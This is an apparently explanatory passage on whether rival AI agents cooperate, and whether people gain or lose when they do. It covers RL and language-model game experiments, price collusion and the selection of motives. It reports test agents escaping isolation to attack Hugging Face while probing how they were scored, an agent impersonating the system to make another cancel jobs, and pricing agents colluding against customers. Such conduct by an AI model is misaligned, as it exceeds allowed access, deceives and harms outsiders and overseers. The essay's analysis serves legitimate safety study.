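These agents could see each other's rewards, which is unrealistic outside a simulation. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) removed this ability in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*. Each of their agents learns to predict its own reward from what happens to it. It then applies the same prediction to what it sees happening to others, to estimate what it would have earned in their place. This estimate goes into a standard social preference, such as inequity aversion or a wish for others to do well. The paper compares these agents with agents that could see the true rewards and with selfish agents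 trained by PPO, a widely used learning algorithm.

- **Escape Room, with five agents in the main test.** At least three agents must pull a lever, at a cost of 1 each, to open a door that is worth 10 to anyone standing at it. The selfish agents never learned to pull the lever and earned nothing. The best agents with self-referenced preferences reached the highest possible total of 17.
- **Clean Up, with five agents.** The most productive group used true rewards and a plain wish for others to do well. It collected 1,530 apples, but its poorest member got none, and two agents did 96% of the cleaning. The best group of inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards collected about 12% fewer apples and shared both the apples and the cleaning almost equally.
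- **Commons Harvest, with seven agents.** Agents had to hold back so that apples could regrow. One kind of self-referenced learner doubled the selfish agents' total. Agents that could see true rewards produced more still, but the extra apples went almost entirely to one agent.

In Escape Room, the same agents pulled the lever in every episode. They lost 1 each time and would have been better off if nobody had cooperated. Built-in concern for others can raise the group's total reward while leaving some of the agents that have it worse off. Adding a record of past earnings spread the losses more evenly, but the group then earned only about a quarter of the best possible total.

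Estimating another party's welfare from one's own reward works best when both parties want the same things. Mohamed and colleagues tested a small difference in what agents value in Clean Up by making apples worth twice as much to two of the five agents. Groups using estimated rewards still shared more evenly than groups using true rewards, but no group gave more apples to the agents that valued them more. An AI system's goals could differ from people's far more than this. If A judged people's welfare by its own goal, it would rate a family with many processors as very well off.

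In all this work, researchers chose the preference and tuned its strength. The experiments show that concern for others can lead agents to cooperate, but they don't show whether competition would produce that concern. A later section covers whether selection could produce such preferences without a designer. In the main experiments, all the agents in a group also learned in the same way, so the results don't show whether the preferences would last if the group included an agent without them.

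### What happens to an agent that never retaliates

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) did run that test in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*. Their agent observes only its own reward, but that isn't all it pursues. It learns to predict how its partner will respond to each of its possible actions, and estimates how good the result would be for an agent in the partner's place. It then adds a multiple of this estimate to the value it expects for itself. Its concern for its partner is therefore designed in, as it is in the self-referenced agents, though this agent has a more detailed model of its partner than they do.

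The games had two players and included three classics, each played repeatedly. The prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the one between A and B, except that a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5. In the stag hunt, hunting together is best for both, but hunting alone is worse than foraging. In the traveller's dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers differ, the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other player gets the lower number minus 2.

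When two of the new agents played each other, they reached the highest total reward in all three games and did better than six other learning algorithms, including one that trained both players on their combined reward. They also succeeded when the two players had different payoffs.

The result changed when the partner was a selfish agent trained with PPO. Morri and colleagues first tried an agent that always followed its cooperative strategy, then one that could retaliate. The second agent tracked how much worse its partner's moves were than those it expected from a cooperative partner. When the shortfall passed a threshold, the agent switched for a fixed time to a strategy meant to hurt the partner, then returned to cooperation. The table shows average rewards near the end of training. The agents in the retaliation column learned both strategies while they played.

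| | Agent that never retaliates | Its selfish partner | Total with retaliation | Total for two selfish agents | Best possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.7 | 3.7 | 5.99 | 2 | 6 |
| Stag hunt | 2.9 | 3.8 | 7.98 | 4 | 8 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 4.9 | 8.5 | 16.8 | 14 | 20 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent that never retaliated got less than the payoff of 1 it would have got from mutual defection. The selfish partner learned to cooperate when the other agent retaliated against defection, not because it was treated well. If people had no way to penalize an AI system, treating it generously would not by itself give it a reason to be generous in return.

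Retaliation helped less in a small version of Clean Up, where agents can also zap each other out of action for five rounds. Two selfish agents scored 14 in total, compared with 16 for a selfish agent and a partner that retaliated, and 18 for a selfish agent and a partner that did not. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The retaliating agents attempted more than five times as many zaps during training as pairs of purely cooperative agents. An agent that has been zapped can't clean, so punishing a partner can reduce your own reward when you need its work.

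### When the setting does the work

Agents may also cooperate because the rules of the game reward it, for example by letting them choose their partners. Morri and colleagues describe an experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues (2020) in which agents could see what others had recently done before choosing whom to play with. The agents learned to choose cooperators and avoid defectors, which is in effect tit-for-tat. In work by Leung and colleagues (2026), agents combined their own experience with limited observations of games between others.

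Partner choice, like the bidding for the town's power station, protects a weak party only as long as that party has something to offer.

Reputation extends the idea to agents that rarely meet the same partner twice. *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents COOPER, a method in which each agent rates every other agent between −1 and 1 and shares its ratings with its neighbours. Each agent updates its ratings using its neighbours' ratings and its own last two games with a partner. The agents have no preset rules for what a good rating means or how to respond to one. They learn both mainly from the game's rewards, though the training also nudges each agent's ratings towards its neighbours' average.

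The experiments involved ten agents, paired at random in every round. In the donation game, one agent can give up some reward so that the other gains more. When the giver lost 0.1 and the recipient gained 0.5, agents trained with PPO stopped giving, while COOPER agents learned to give often. COOPER agents also gave often when the giver lost 0.3. When Song and colleagues removed the shared ratings, cooperation fell significantly, and when they removed the ratings based on direct experience, it never developed. In a more complex game about collecting coins, the improvement was only moderate.

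Some odd norms emerged. When every agent was connected to every other, agents tended to defect against partners they had just cooperated with and cooperate with those they had just defected against. So a high rate of cooperation doesn't mean the agents learned anything people would recognise as fairness.

Song and colleagues also placed a single COOPER agent among agents that followed fixed rules, and compared it with four other learning methods, three of which used reputation. Among agents that defected unless a partner's rating was high, the COOPER agent kept cooperating until its own rating was high. The other agents then began to cooperate with it and with one another. Without it, they would have kept defecting against one another. This is good evidence that learned cooperation can survive unfamiliar partners, but the test included no partners that always defected, only ones willing to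 cooperate with an agent that had a good reputation.

Agents can also compensate each other. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) designed a method called DRIVE, in which agents tell their neighbours their rewards and adjust their own by the difference. If A kept defecting while B cooperated, the exchange would change A's reward from 5 to 0 and B's from 0 to 5. Cooperating then earns a higher reward than defecting, whatever the other agent does.

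The researchers tested the DRIVE incentive scheme in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a coin game with two or four agents, and a harvest game with twelve. They compared it with independent learning and three other incentive schemes. For the two-agent games, they also compared it with published results for LOLA and a later method of the same kind. DRIVE and an older scheme, MATE, produced the most cooperation in the coin and harvest games. When the researchers changed the scale of the rewards during training, DRIVE mostly kept agents cooperating, while MATE usually did much worse.

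But this cooperation comes from the rules of the exchange, and Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false reports could undermine it. If no agent takes part, the group goes back to independent learning, and mutual defection can return. A misaligned system that could profit from defecting would have little reason to hand over the proceeds unless someone could force it to.

### Agents with unequal power

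These experiments are a reason to hope that rival AI systems of similar strength will cooperate. They are much weaker evidence that AI systems will cooperate with people who no longer have leverage, because the agents mostly have the same abilities. Each can usually refuse to cooperate, damage a partner's reputation or fire a beam. Where the agents differ, the differences are mild, such as one player having different payoffs or some agents having more neighbours. None of the experiments includes a party that others can permanently remove, or one whose work the others gradually stop needing.

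The prey in Wolfpack comes closest to a party without power, and the wolves cooperate to catch it. Their reward doesn't depend on how the prey fares, so better cooperation between them only makes the prey worse off. Agents that learn to cooperate with each other can harm outsiders by doing so, as pricing algorithms harm customers when they learn to keep prices high.

One test in the COOPER experiments had a more hopeful result. Song and colleagues placed one COOPER agent in a group with two agents that always cooperated, two that defected against partners with low ratings, and five that played a version of tit-for-tat. Much like Morri and colleagues' agent that never retaliated, the two unconditional cooperators would cooperate however badly others treated them. The COOPER agent took only slight advantage of this, cooperating with them a little less often than with the others, because defecting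 every time would have damaged its reputation in the rest of the group.

As with the common law that Hanson relies on, the other agents provided the protection. They counted bad behaviour towards the unconditional cooperators against the agent responsible, because the researchers had programmed them to use shared ratings in this way. AI systems that learned their own standards might ignore complaints from people.

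A direct test of the bargaining models would require only small changes to existing games. In Gathering, researchers could weaken one agent's beam in stages until it had no effect. In Clean Up, they could increase one agent's cleaning speed until it no longer needed the others' work. If the stronger agent treated the weaker one worse as the weaker agent lost leverage, that would support the models. Researchers could also train agents as equals, stop their learning, and then take away one side's power. The stronger agent might keep cooperating out of habit. Letting it learn again would show how long the habit lasts once cooperation no longer earns a reward.

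## When language-model agents cooperate, do people gain or lose?

The small agents in Gathering and Clean Up had to learn each game from scratch. Developers have already trained language models on text about cooperation, revenge and the prisoner's dilemma, and have usually trained them further to be helpful assistants. Researchers can describe a game to a model in a few paragraphs and it will play immediately. How it plays depends on the model, the game and sometimes a single sentence in the instructions.

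### Grudges and deadlines

Early results were mixed. In *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), three models tended to be more cooperative than people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Akata, Schulz and colleagues found in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025) that OpenAI's GPT-4 was much harsher. The players in their version knew it would last ten rounds. Each player got 8 if both cooperated and 5 if both defected, while a lone defector got 10 and its partner got nothing.

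GPT-4 started by cooperating but never cooperated again after its partner defected once, even when the partner was a simple program that cooperated in every later round. If the program defected in the first of ten rounds, GPT-4 would get 0 in that round and 10 in each of the other nine, for a total of 90. Because the program never retaliated, this was more than the 72 GPT-4 would get by cooperating again from the second round. The program would get 10, compared with 82 if GPT-4 did so.

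It isn't clear that GPT-4 was calculating this. Defection is the equilibrium when both players know which round is last, but GPT-4 didn't change its play in the last round. Its play also didn't change when the researchers varied the chance of another round. It did start cooperating again when they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play against GPT-4. For some of them, GPT-4 predicted the person's next move before choosing its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, this slightly increased mutual cooperation but made no clear difference to people's scores. Predicting first did raise people's scores in a game where both players gain by making the same choice but each prefers a different one. People often solve this game by taking turns, but without the prediction step GPT-4 normally kept choosing the option it preferred, even though it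 could predict the moves of a partner that alternated.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) replaced the known last round with a fixed chance that the game would end after each round. Their payoffs match those for A and B in the first section, where cooperation required a weight of at least 0.5 on the next round. The table shows how often two small models cooperated in tournaments against each other and ten programmed strategies.

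| Chance of ending after each round | Weight on the next round | Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash | OpenAI's GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini behaved roughly as the theory predicts, cooperating while the future mattered and stopping almost completely when it didn't. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating, although its instructions were to maximise its score. After each phase of the tournament, successful strategies gained copies and unsuccessful ones lost them. In the 75% tournament, Gemini grew from two of the 24 players to 16, and GPT-4o mini had died out by the third of five phases.

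If people were about to lose their leverage over an AI system, cooperation like Gemini's would do little to protect them. GPT-4o mini's cooperation seems closer to a habit, so it might last longer, but the next round of training could remove it. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so the exact rates could easily have been different. In another of their tournaments, played mainly among language models with a 10% chance of ending, Gemini, GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku all cooperated more than 92% of the time.

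### Who pays into the common pot

Punishing a defector without hurting everyone else is harder when there are more than two players. Economists study this with public goods games, in which each player can keep its money or pay some into a common pot. The pot grows, and the players share it equally, no matter how much each paid in.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of the same model play such a game for 15 rounds. Each copy received 20 tokens a round, and any tokens put into the pot grew by 60%. If all seven share one pot, each token contributed returns 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.23 to the player who contributed it, so each player does best by contributing nothing, whatever the others do.

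In each round, the players also chose between two groups, each with its own pot. In one group, members received another 20 tokens to spend on rewarding or punishing each other. Each reward or punishment cost one token; a reward gave the recipient one token, and a punishment took three from its target. If everyone joined that group and nobody used rewards or punishments, each player would earn 52 tokens a round with full contributions and 40 with none.

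The researchers compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They classed a player as a free-rider if it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average paid in, out of 20 | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 9.3 | 7% |
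| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The last five rows are reasoning models, all from OpenAI. In an earlier experiment with a similar design, people paid in an average of 18.3. o1-mini explained that paying nothing would maximise its own payoff, although the instructions deliberately gave the models no goal. By the end, usually nobody in its groups was paying anything. Llama's cooperation and o1-mini's free-riding largely persisted across variations in the rules and wording.

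The experiment is good evidence that better reasoning doesn't guarantee cooperation, but the title *Corrupted by Reasoning* suggests that reasoning causes free-riding, for which the evidence is much weaker. o3-mini's average contribution rose with its reasoning effort, although at high effort its groups swung between cooperation and defection. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from one run each.

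The cooperative models might also be easy to exploit. People in the earlier experiment used 1.66 punishments for every reward, while every model in this one preferred rewards, and GPT-4o hardly punished at all. All seven players in a group were the same model, so the cooperative models never played with o1-mini. If they had, they might have fared like Morri and colleagues' agent that never retaliated.

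Later experiments had similarly mixed results. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes GovSim, a test in which most groups of language models failed to preserve a shared, renewable resource. It also cites 2026 work in which capable models failed to coordinate even when coordinating had no downside for them. The paper recommends treating cooperation as a result of the whole situation rather than a fixed property of a model.

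More advanced models share unevenly as well. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave one agent a job that filled a shared computing queue, then added a second agent that could do nothing unless the first gave up some of its places. Grok 4.3 gave up places most readily, followed by GPT-5.5, while Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were less willing. When the first agent refused, the second occasionally tried to cheat. One Gemini agent posed as the computer system and ordered a Kimi agent to cancel its own jobs. The agents that received such messages generally recognised the trick. (The study's main subject is whether models show concern for each other, which a later section takes up.)

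### When the partners are sellers

In all of these games, cooperation benefits all the players. Two sellers that keep their prices high are cooperating in the same sense, but their customers pay more than they would if one seller defected by undercutting the other.

Software could learn this kind of cooperation before capable language models existed. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had simple reinforcement-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program was rewarded for its own profit and couldn't send messages to the others. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, though nobody had told them to collude.

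To test whether prices were high only because the programs had failed to learn how to compete, the researchers forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The punishment was temporary, unlike GPT-4's, but it was enough to make undercutting unprofitable.

To see why, suppose that in a simplified market, A and B each sell a water test that costs $4 to supply. The 100 customers buy from the cheaper seller, or split equally between the two if the prices match.

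1. Both charge $8. Each sells 50 tests and earns $200 a round.
2. A cuts its price to $7, sells 100 tests and earns $300.
3. B responds, and both charge $5 for two rounds. Each earns $50 a round.
4. Both go back to $8.

A earns $400 over the three rounds from its price cut to the end of the punishment. It would have earned $600 by leaving its price alone, so it learns not to cut. During the punishment, customers together save $300 a round compared with the high price. They do best during the price war, but the threat of one keeps prices high the rest of the time.

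Calvano and colleagues' programs needed a very long period of practice, which might have limited their use in real markets, but language models need much less. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that pricing agents built on language models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level, again without any instruction to collude. Apparently harmless changes to the wording of the agents' instructions substantially changed how high prices went. The agents kept prices high partly to avoid price wars.

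Sellers that can write to each other may not need to learn through punishment. In Li and colleagues' simulated vending-machine market, rival businesses sometimes emailed each other to try to coordinate prices. Such attempts can still fail, since a seller can agree to a price and then undercut it.

These results weaken the hope that rival AI systems will bid for people's help. In the earlier bargaining example, people did much better with competing systems than with a single powerful one, but only because the rivals kept outbidding each other. If each system learns that its rivals retaliate when it raises its bid, they could all end up making offers close to those of a single system, without discussing it.

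People would have some ways to resist collusion. Sellers can punish undercutting only if they can detect it, so a buyer that negotiates privately makes collusion harder. Repeated dealings make it easier. If a town sells one power station by sealed bids, A and B each have a strong reason to break an agreement to bid low, and little opportunity to punish each other afterwards. The town is in a much weaker position if it buys electricity from them every day at prices both can see.

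### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that a large group of its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

The agents were supposed to be working in isolation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to understand how the test scored them, which METR considered a better explanation than an attempt to steal the answers.

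Cassel and colleagues report that METR attributed the agents' cooperation to "a general inclination to help their peers." Some agents also risked their own scores to test techniques that would be useful to the others.

These agents would look highly cooperative in a public goods game. Each risky experiment required a sacrifice from one agent and gave the whole group information, which is the kind of contribution that o1-mini did not make. A group of free riders would probably have done Hugging Face less harm, because fewer agents would have spent effort on techniques that mainly helped other agents.

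The incident is still weak evidence about rivals. All the agents came from one developer, and nothing suggests that their goals conflicted. Cassel and colleagues point out that the agents may have regarded the whole group as a single self, in which case an agent that gave up its own score wasn't making a sacrifice for anyone else. The incident does show that giving agents separate tasks and scores doesn't make them compete. A company that has copies of one model check each other's work can't assume that the copies will do so independently.

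About 500 of the agents did not join the attack, but that alone could not protect Hugging Face, because 700 agents were enough to carry it out. An agent that refuses to take part is much less useful to people outside such a group than one that also raises the alarm.

### Would a varied population keep any one system from dominating?

If groups of similar agents are dangerous, a mixture of very different ones might be safer. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) recommend maintaining such a mixture in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*. They argue that complete alignment is mathematically impossible, so people should instead encourage competition among AI systems with different goals and side with the friendliest ones, so that no single system can dominate.

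Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues base their impossibility argument on Alan Turing's proof that no general method can tell, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. They infer that nobody can fully predict or control a sufficiently general AI system. But a limit on methods that must work for every program doesn't prevent engineers from building a particular program whose behaviour they can check. The researchers also say that the same proof makes it impossible to steer an AI system. That claim is hard to reconcile with their own proposal, which relies on people and friendly AI systems steering the unfriendly ones.

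The case for variety rests partly on probability. If agents have unrelated goals, the chance that all of them turn harmful falls quickly as their number grows. If five agents each have an independent 50% chance of being harmful, the chance that all five are harmful is only about 3%. But there is a 97% chance that at least one is harmful and a 50% chance that at least three are, which was enough to remove people in the coalition model with five AI systems. The calculation also assumes independence, which is doubtful for models that make so many of the same mistakes.

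In their experiment, language models debated ten questions, such as how to stop the exploitation of natural resources and whether to allow euthanasia in any case of suffering. One group contained well-known models from large companies, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, along with a person whose task was to provoke them and change their minds. The other contained open models, which anyone can download and modify, and two of these acted as provocateurs. Mistral-OpenOrca argued aggressively against putting people first, and TinyLlama proposed extreme measures such as government by AI.

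The researchers scored how stable each agent's opinion was from one comment to the next, based on changes in meaning (40%), emotional tone (30%) and text complexity (30%). They counted a change of opinion when an agent's score fell below a threshold. They attributed the change to a provocateur if the provocateur's comments were close enough in time and meaning, or if shifts in those comments matched the changes in the agent's score.

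The company models mostly kept to similar, cautious views. The open models' opinions changed more often and varied more, sometimes forming 12 or more clusters of meaning, compared with at most five for the company models. The provocateurs influenced most of the open models. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues interpret this variety as resilience and as support for the idea that misaligned agents can counterbalance one another.

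The experiment can show that some groups of models disagree more than others and are easier to sway in conversation. Even this comparison has problems, because the open group faced two AI provocateurs while the other group faced one person. An agent could also count as having changed its mind when it had only defended the same view in longer, angrier sentences.

The study can't show that variety prevents domination, because no agent could acquire computing power, form a binding alliance or remove another agent. The planned environment included resources and possible conflicts, but the reported results concern opinions and tone. If friendly systems can talk harmful ones out of an attack, harmful systems may also be able to persuade friendly ones to attack. Two of the open models, Qwen and Dolphin-Phi, often agreed with the provocateurs.

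A more relevant experiment would give the agents something to compete for and include people too weak to defend it. Researchers could compare a group of similar agents with a varied one and count how often each took what the people had. The coalition model suggests that the balance of strength would matter at least as much as the variety of goals.

### Who was part of the deal

Of these cases, only the games between GPT-4 and the 195 volunteers included people as players. Volunteers who disliked GPT-4's conduct could respond by defecting, so GPT-4 could lose points by treating them badly. This protected the volunteers only partly, since they still lost points to GPT-4's stubbornness, but they did better when GPT-4 was made better at cooperating.

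The customers in the pricing studies, who were simulated, had a smaller role. They could choose between sellers, but they had no part in the understanding that kept both prices high, and they paid more as a result. Hugging Face had no role in the cooperation among OpenAI's agents and was harmed by the attack. In these cases, people were worse off the more successfully the AI systems cooperated.

A test that only rewards cooperation would therefore be a poor test of safety. Sellers that never undercut each other would score perfectly, and so would agents that sacrificed their own scores to help with an attack. Researchers could easily add an outsider to the standard games. In a public goods game, for instance, some of the money in the pot could come from a person who isn't playing. A model that contributes generously in the ordinary game but refuses in the altered one would be much more reassuring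 than one that contributes in both.

None of this is strong evidence about misaligned systems with settled goals of their own. Developers trained these models to be helpful, and in several experiments researchers also told them to pursue points or profit. One remark about mistakes made GPT-4 more forgiving, and small changes in wording affected the sellers' prices. A system with a settled goal might use such remarks as information, but they shouldn't change its goal.

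The training could also have made the models look more cooperative with each other than misaligned rivals would be. An agent that has learned to help whoever asks may help another agent as readily as it helps a person, which could explain some of the solidarity in the Hugging Face attack. A and B might have no such habit. They would then need punishments, enforceable agreements or a shared interest to cooperate, whether with each other against people or with people.

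## Can competition select for concern for others' welfare?

So far, A and B have kept the same goals, but competition can also change which goals exist. If customers abandon one variant of an AI system and its developer makes a million copies of another, the second variant's goals spread. A variant that cares about people gives up something for them, so to spread it needs an advantage that makes up for the loss. Biologists and economists have worked on this problem for decades, because animals and people also make sacrifices to help each other.

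### How caring can pay

The biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the best-known answer in 1964. Relatives share genes, so a gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread by helping copies of itself. According to Hamilton's rule, it spreads when

r × b > c,

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is how closely the two are related. More exactly, r measures how much more likely the recipient is to carry the gene than a random member of the population. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. If helping costs 1 and brings the recipient 3, a gene for helping siblings spreads, because 1.5 is more than 1. A gene for helping cousins doesn't, because 0.375 is less than 1.

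Helping unrelated animals can pay if they return the favour often enough, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It can also pay by attracting partners. If others prefer to hunt, trade or mate with generous individuals, generosity works like advertising. (Partner choice had a similar effect on some of the learning agents described earlier.)

These explanations cover why helping spreads but leave open what the helper wants. A mother feeds her child because she loves the child, not to spread her genes. The genes behind that love spread because it led her ancestors to care for their children. Selection can therefore produce real concern for another's welfare, even though it favours only what spreads. But love may have been the easiest way to make an animal with limited foresight help reliably, and a system that can work out exactly when helping benefits it has less need for such concern.

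The economist Robert Frank argued in 1987 that even people who are good at calculating their own interest might do better with a conscience, as long as others could recognize it. An employer who can tell that someone would feel too guilty to steal will trust her alone with the cash box, a job she wouldn't get if she were known to steal whenever she could gain from it. Signs such as blushing help others recognize a conscience because they are hard to fake.

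A simplified example shows how easy to detect an AI system's conscience must be. A person decides whether to let an AI system manage some money. If she doesn't, they each get 1. If she does, a system with a conscience earns 3 for each of them, while a system without one takes 5 and leaves her nothing.

If she can tell which systems have a conscience, she trusts only those, and they get 3 each while the others get 1. If she can't tell, she trusts both kinds or neither. As long as she trusts both, systems without a conscience get 5 each and spread. Once fewer than a third of systems have a conscience, trusting a system brings her less than 1 on average, so she stops.

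Most real cases fall in between. Suppose people trust a system with a conscience with probability t and one without with probability f. Their average payoffs are 1 + 2t and 1 + 4f, so the system with a conscience does better only if t is more than twice f. If t is 0.9, it does better when f is 0.4 but not when f is 0.5. A language model can write a moving apology whatever its goals are, so people probably can't tell the two kinds of system apart that well from what they say about their feelings.

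### Which preferences survive

Economists have generalised this reasoning by separating preferences from material payoffs. A party's preferences determine what it chooses, and its material payoff, such as profit or offspring, determines how many of its kind there will be later. A party may care about anything, but preferences that lead to low material payoffs die out.

In 2007, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed that the result depends on whether parties can see each other's preferences. In their model, members of a large population play a game in random pairs. When preferences are visible, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that the population couldn't do better by all switching to another strategy. If preferences are hidden, it must instead be a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs.

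The prisoner's dilemma shows why. Suppose everyone defects and gets 1. A few newcomers appear who prefer to cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else. If they can recognise one another, they get 3 when they meet and 1 otherwise, so they spread. Suppose instead that everyone cooperates and preferences are hidden. A newcomer that cares only about its own payoff defects and gets 5 from every cooperator, because its partners can't tell it apart from the others. Such newcomers spread until everyone defects.

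Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya also found that even a slight chance of players seeing each other's preferences can destabilize some inefficient equilibria that would be stable if preferences were completely hidden. That is encouraging, but "efficient" here means good for the players, so two sellers who keep prices high would count as reaching an efficient outcome.

Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull studied what happens when preferences are hidden but parties don't meet at random. In 2013, they showed that selection favours parties that maximise

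(1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x).

Here x is the party's own action, y is its partner's, and π is the party's own material payoff. The first part is the payoff it actually gets, and the second is the payoff it would get if its partner acted as it does, so κ is the weight it gives to what would happen if everyone acted that way. Selection favours a κ equal to the chance that a member of a rare variant meets another member.

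Suppose A has preferences of this kind in the prisoner's dilemma. If B cooperates, A values cooperating at 3 and defecting at

5(1 − κ) + 1κ = 5 − 4κ,

so cooperating is at least as good when κ is 1/2 or more. If B defects, A values cooperating at 3κ and defecting at 1, so cooperating is at least as good when κ is 1/3 or more. With a κ above 1/2, A cooperates whatever B does.

The same calculation shows why selection favours this weight. Suppose a population of cooperators contains a few defectors. Each defector gets 1 when it meets another defector, which happens with probability κ, and 5 when it meets a cooperator, so it averages 5 − 4κ. Cooperators average about 3. Defectors therefore die out when κ is above 1/2, which is also when A refuses to defect.

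This is not quite concern for welfare, because A considers what it would get itself if its partner did the same, not how its partner is doing. If A instead added α times B's payoff to its own, it would need an α of at least 2/3 to cooperate with a cooperator, since 3 + 3α has to be at least 5. The two preferences could also lead A to treat a partner with unusual needs differently. If A wanted processors, asking what it would like from everyone else might lead it to offer processors to a family that needed food.

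### Concern for copies

AI systems can meet their own type far more often than animals do. A company may run thousands of copies of a model in one data centre and divide work between them. For a variant that deals almost entirely with its own copies, κ is close to 1. Hamilton's rule gives the same result, because r is also close to 1 as long as the variant has other variants to compete against. Competition then favours giving up an hour of computing time whenever a copy gains more than an hour.

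A person is never a copy of an AI system, so neither formula gives people any weight. Selection could even favour a variant that takes from people to help its copies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face helped each other at the company's expense. We would expect this pattern from these formulas, though nothing suggests that selection among the agents produced it.

People might benefit by accident if AI systems couldn't tell them from copies of themselves. Suppose 60% of the parties that a variant deals with online are its copies and the rest are people who cooperate. A variant that cooperates with everyone gets 3 each time. One that defects against everyone gets an average of 2.6, because its copies defect too, so it doesn't spread. But a variant that cooperates with copies and defects against people gets an average of 3.8. Copies could recognise each other with a shared digital signature,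 so people probably wouldn't stay protected for long.

People might benefit more if AI systems' preferences were visible, but people can't yet read a large model's goals from its weights. AI systems might learn to inspect one another before people can inspect them. A system would then benefit from having whatever preferences other AI systems look for in a partner, which might not include concern for people. If people had tools to verify a system's motives, concern for people would have some commercial value, at least while the system still benefited from their trust.

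### Simulations in which motives evolve

Most experiments with learning agents fix the agents' goals. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) instead let the goals evolve, using five-player versions of the apple games Clean Up and Harvest.

Each game lasted 1,000 steps and had five players drawn from a population of 50. In addition to the reward for its own apples, each agent received an internal reward from a tiny neural network. This network's inputs were measures of how well each player had been doing, and it could reward the agent for another's success, penalize it for that success, or give it no weight. Agents learned their behavior through ordinary reinforcement learning. On a slower timescale, an evolutionary process copied the more successful agents' reward networks and made small random changes to them.

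Wang and colleagues compared three arrangements:

- **Separate networks and random groups.** Each agent had its own network, which spread if that agent did well. In Clean Up, the groups ended up with almost no reward, just like agents with no inner reward. In Harvest, they did only moderately better than agents that took every apple as fast as they could.
- **Separate networks and sorted groups.** The researchers placed agents that had recently cooperated with one another. The groups then earned high totals in both games. Sorting agents that had no inner reward made no difference.
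- **A shared network.** All five players used the same network, which spread if the whole group did well. Even in random groups, these agents did as well as the sorted ones, and as well as Hughes and colleagues' hand-designed inequity-averse agents.

The shared network that evolved in Clean Up seems to have simply made agents find each other's rewards rewarding. The one in Harvest was more complex, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this complexity helped stop agents from taking too many apples.

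This is good evidence that selection can produce something like concern without anyone specifying it. It also fits Alger and Weibull's result, because concern evolved where agents mostly met others with similar motives. But ordinary competition failed to produce it. In the arrangements that worked, the researchers either sorted agents by their true record of cooperation or made each network spread according to its group's success. The agents also had perfect information about each other's rewards.

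A shared network's success depended only on the five players' combined score. If the apples had belonged to someone outside the game, a network that made the agents respect her property would have lost to one that didn't. The researchers could have protected her by counting her losses in the score, but her safety would then have depended on their choice to do so.

We have so far learned less about motives from work on selection among language-model agents. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, selection changed the number of copies of each model but not the models themselves. The agents in *Evolving Deception* revised their own strategies, but neither experiment made a model's survival depend on how it treated people outside the game.

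### Natural selection or breeding

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that selection would probably make advanced AI systems selfish. He calls a system selfish if it spreads at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. His argument starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's principle that a population evolves by natural selection if its members vary, some variants spread faster than others, and later members resemble earlier ones. AI systems meet all three conditions, since developers offer different models, drop the unsuccessful ones and base new models on those that did well.

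Hendrycks expects competition to push companies and armies to give the most effective systems more and more control. A system that will break the law when it can get away with it has more options than one that never will, so he expects systems with weak constraints to win. Kinship and reciprocity wouldn't protect people, because people aren't related to AI systems and would have little to offer systems that are better at everything.

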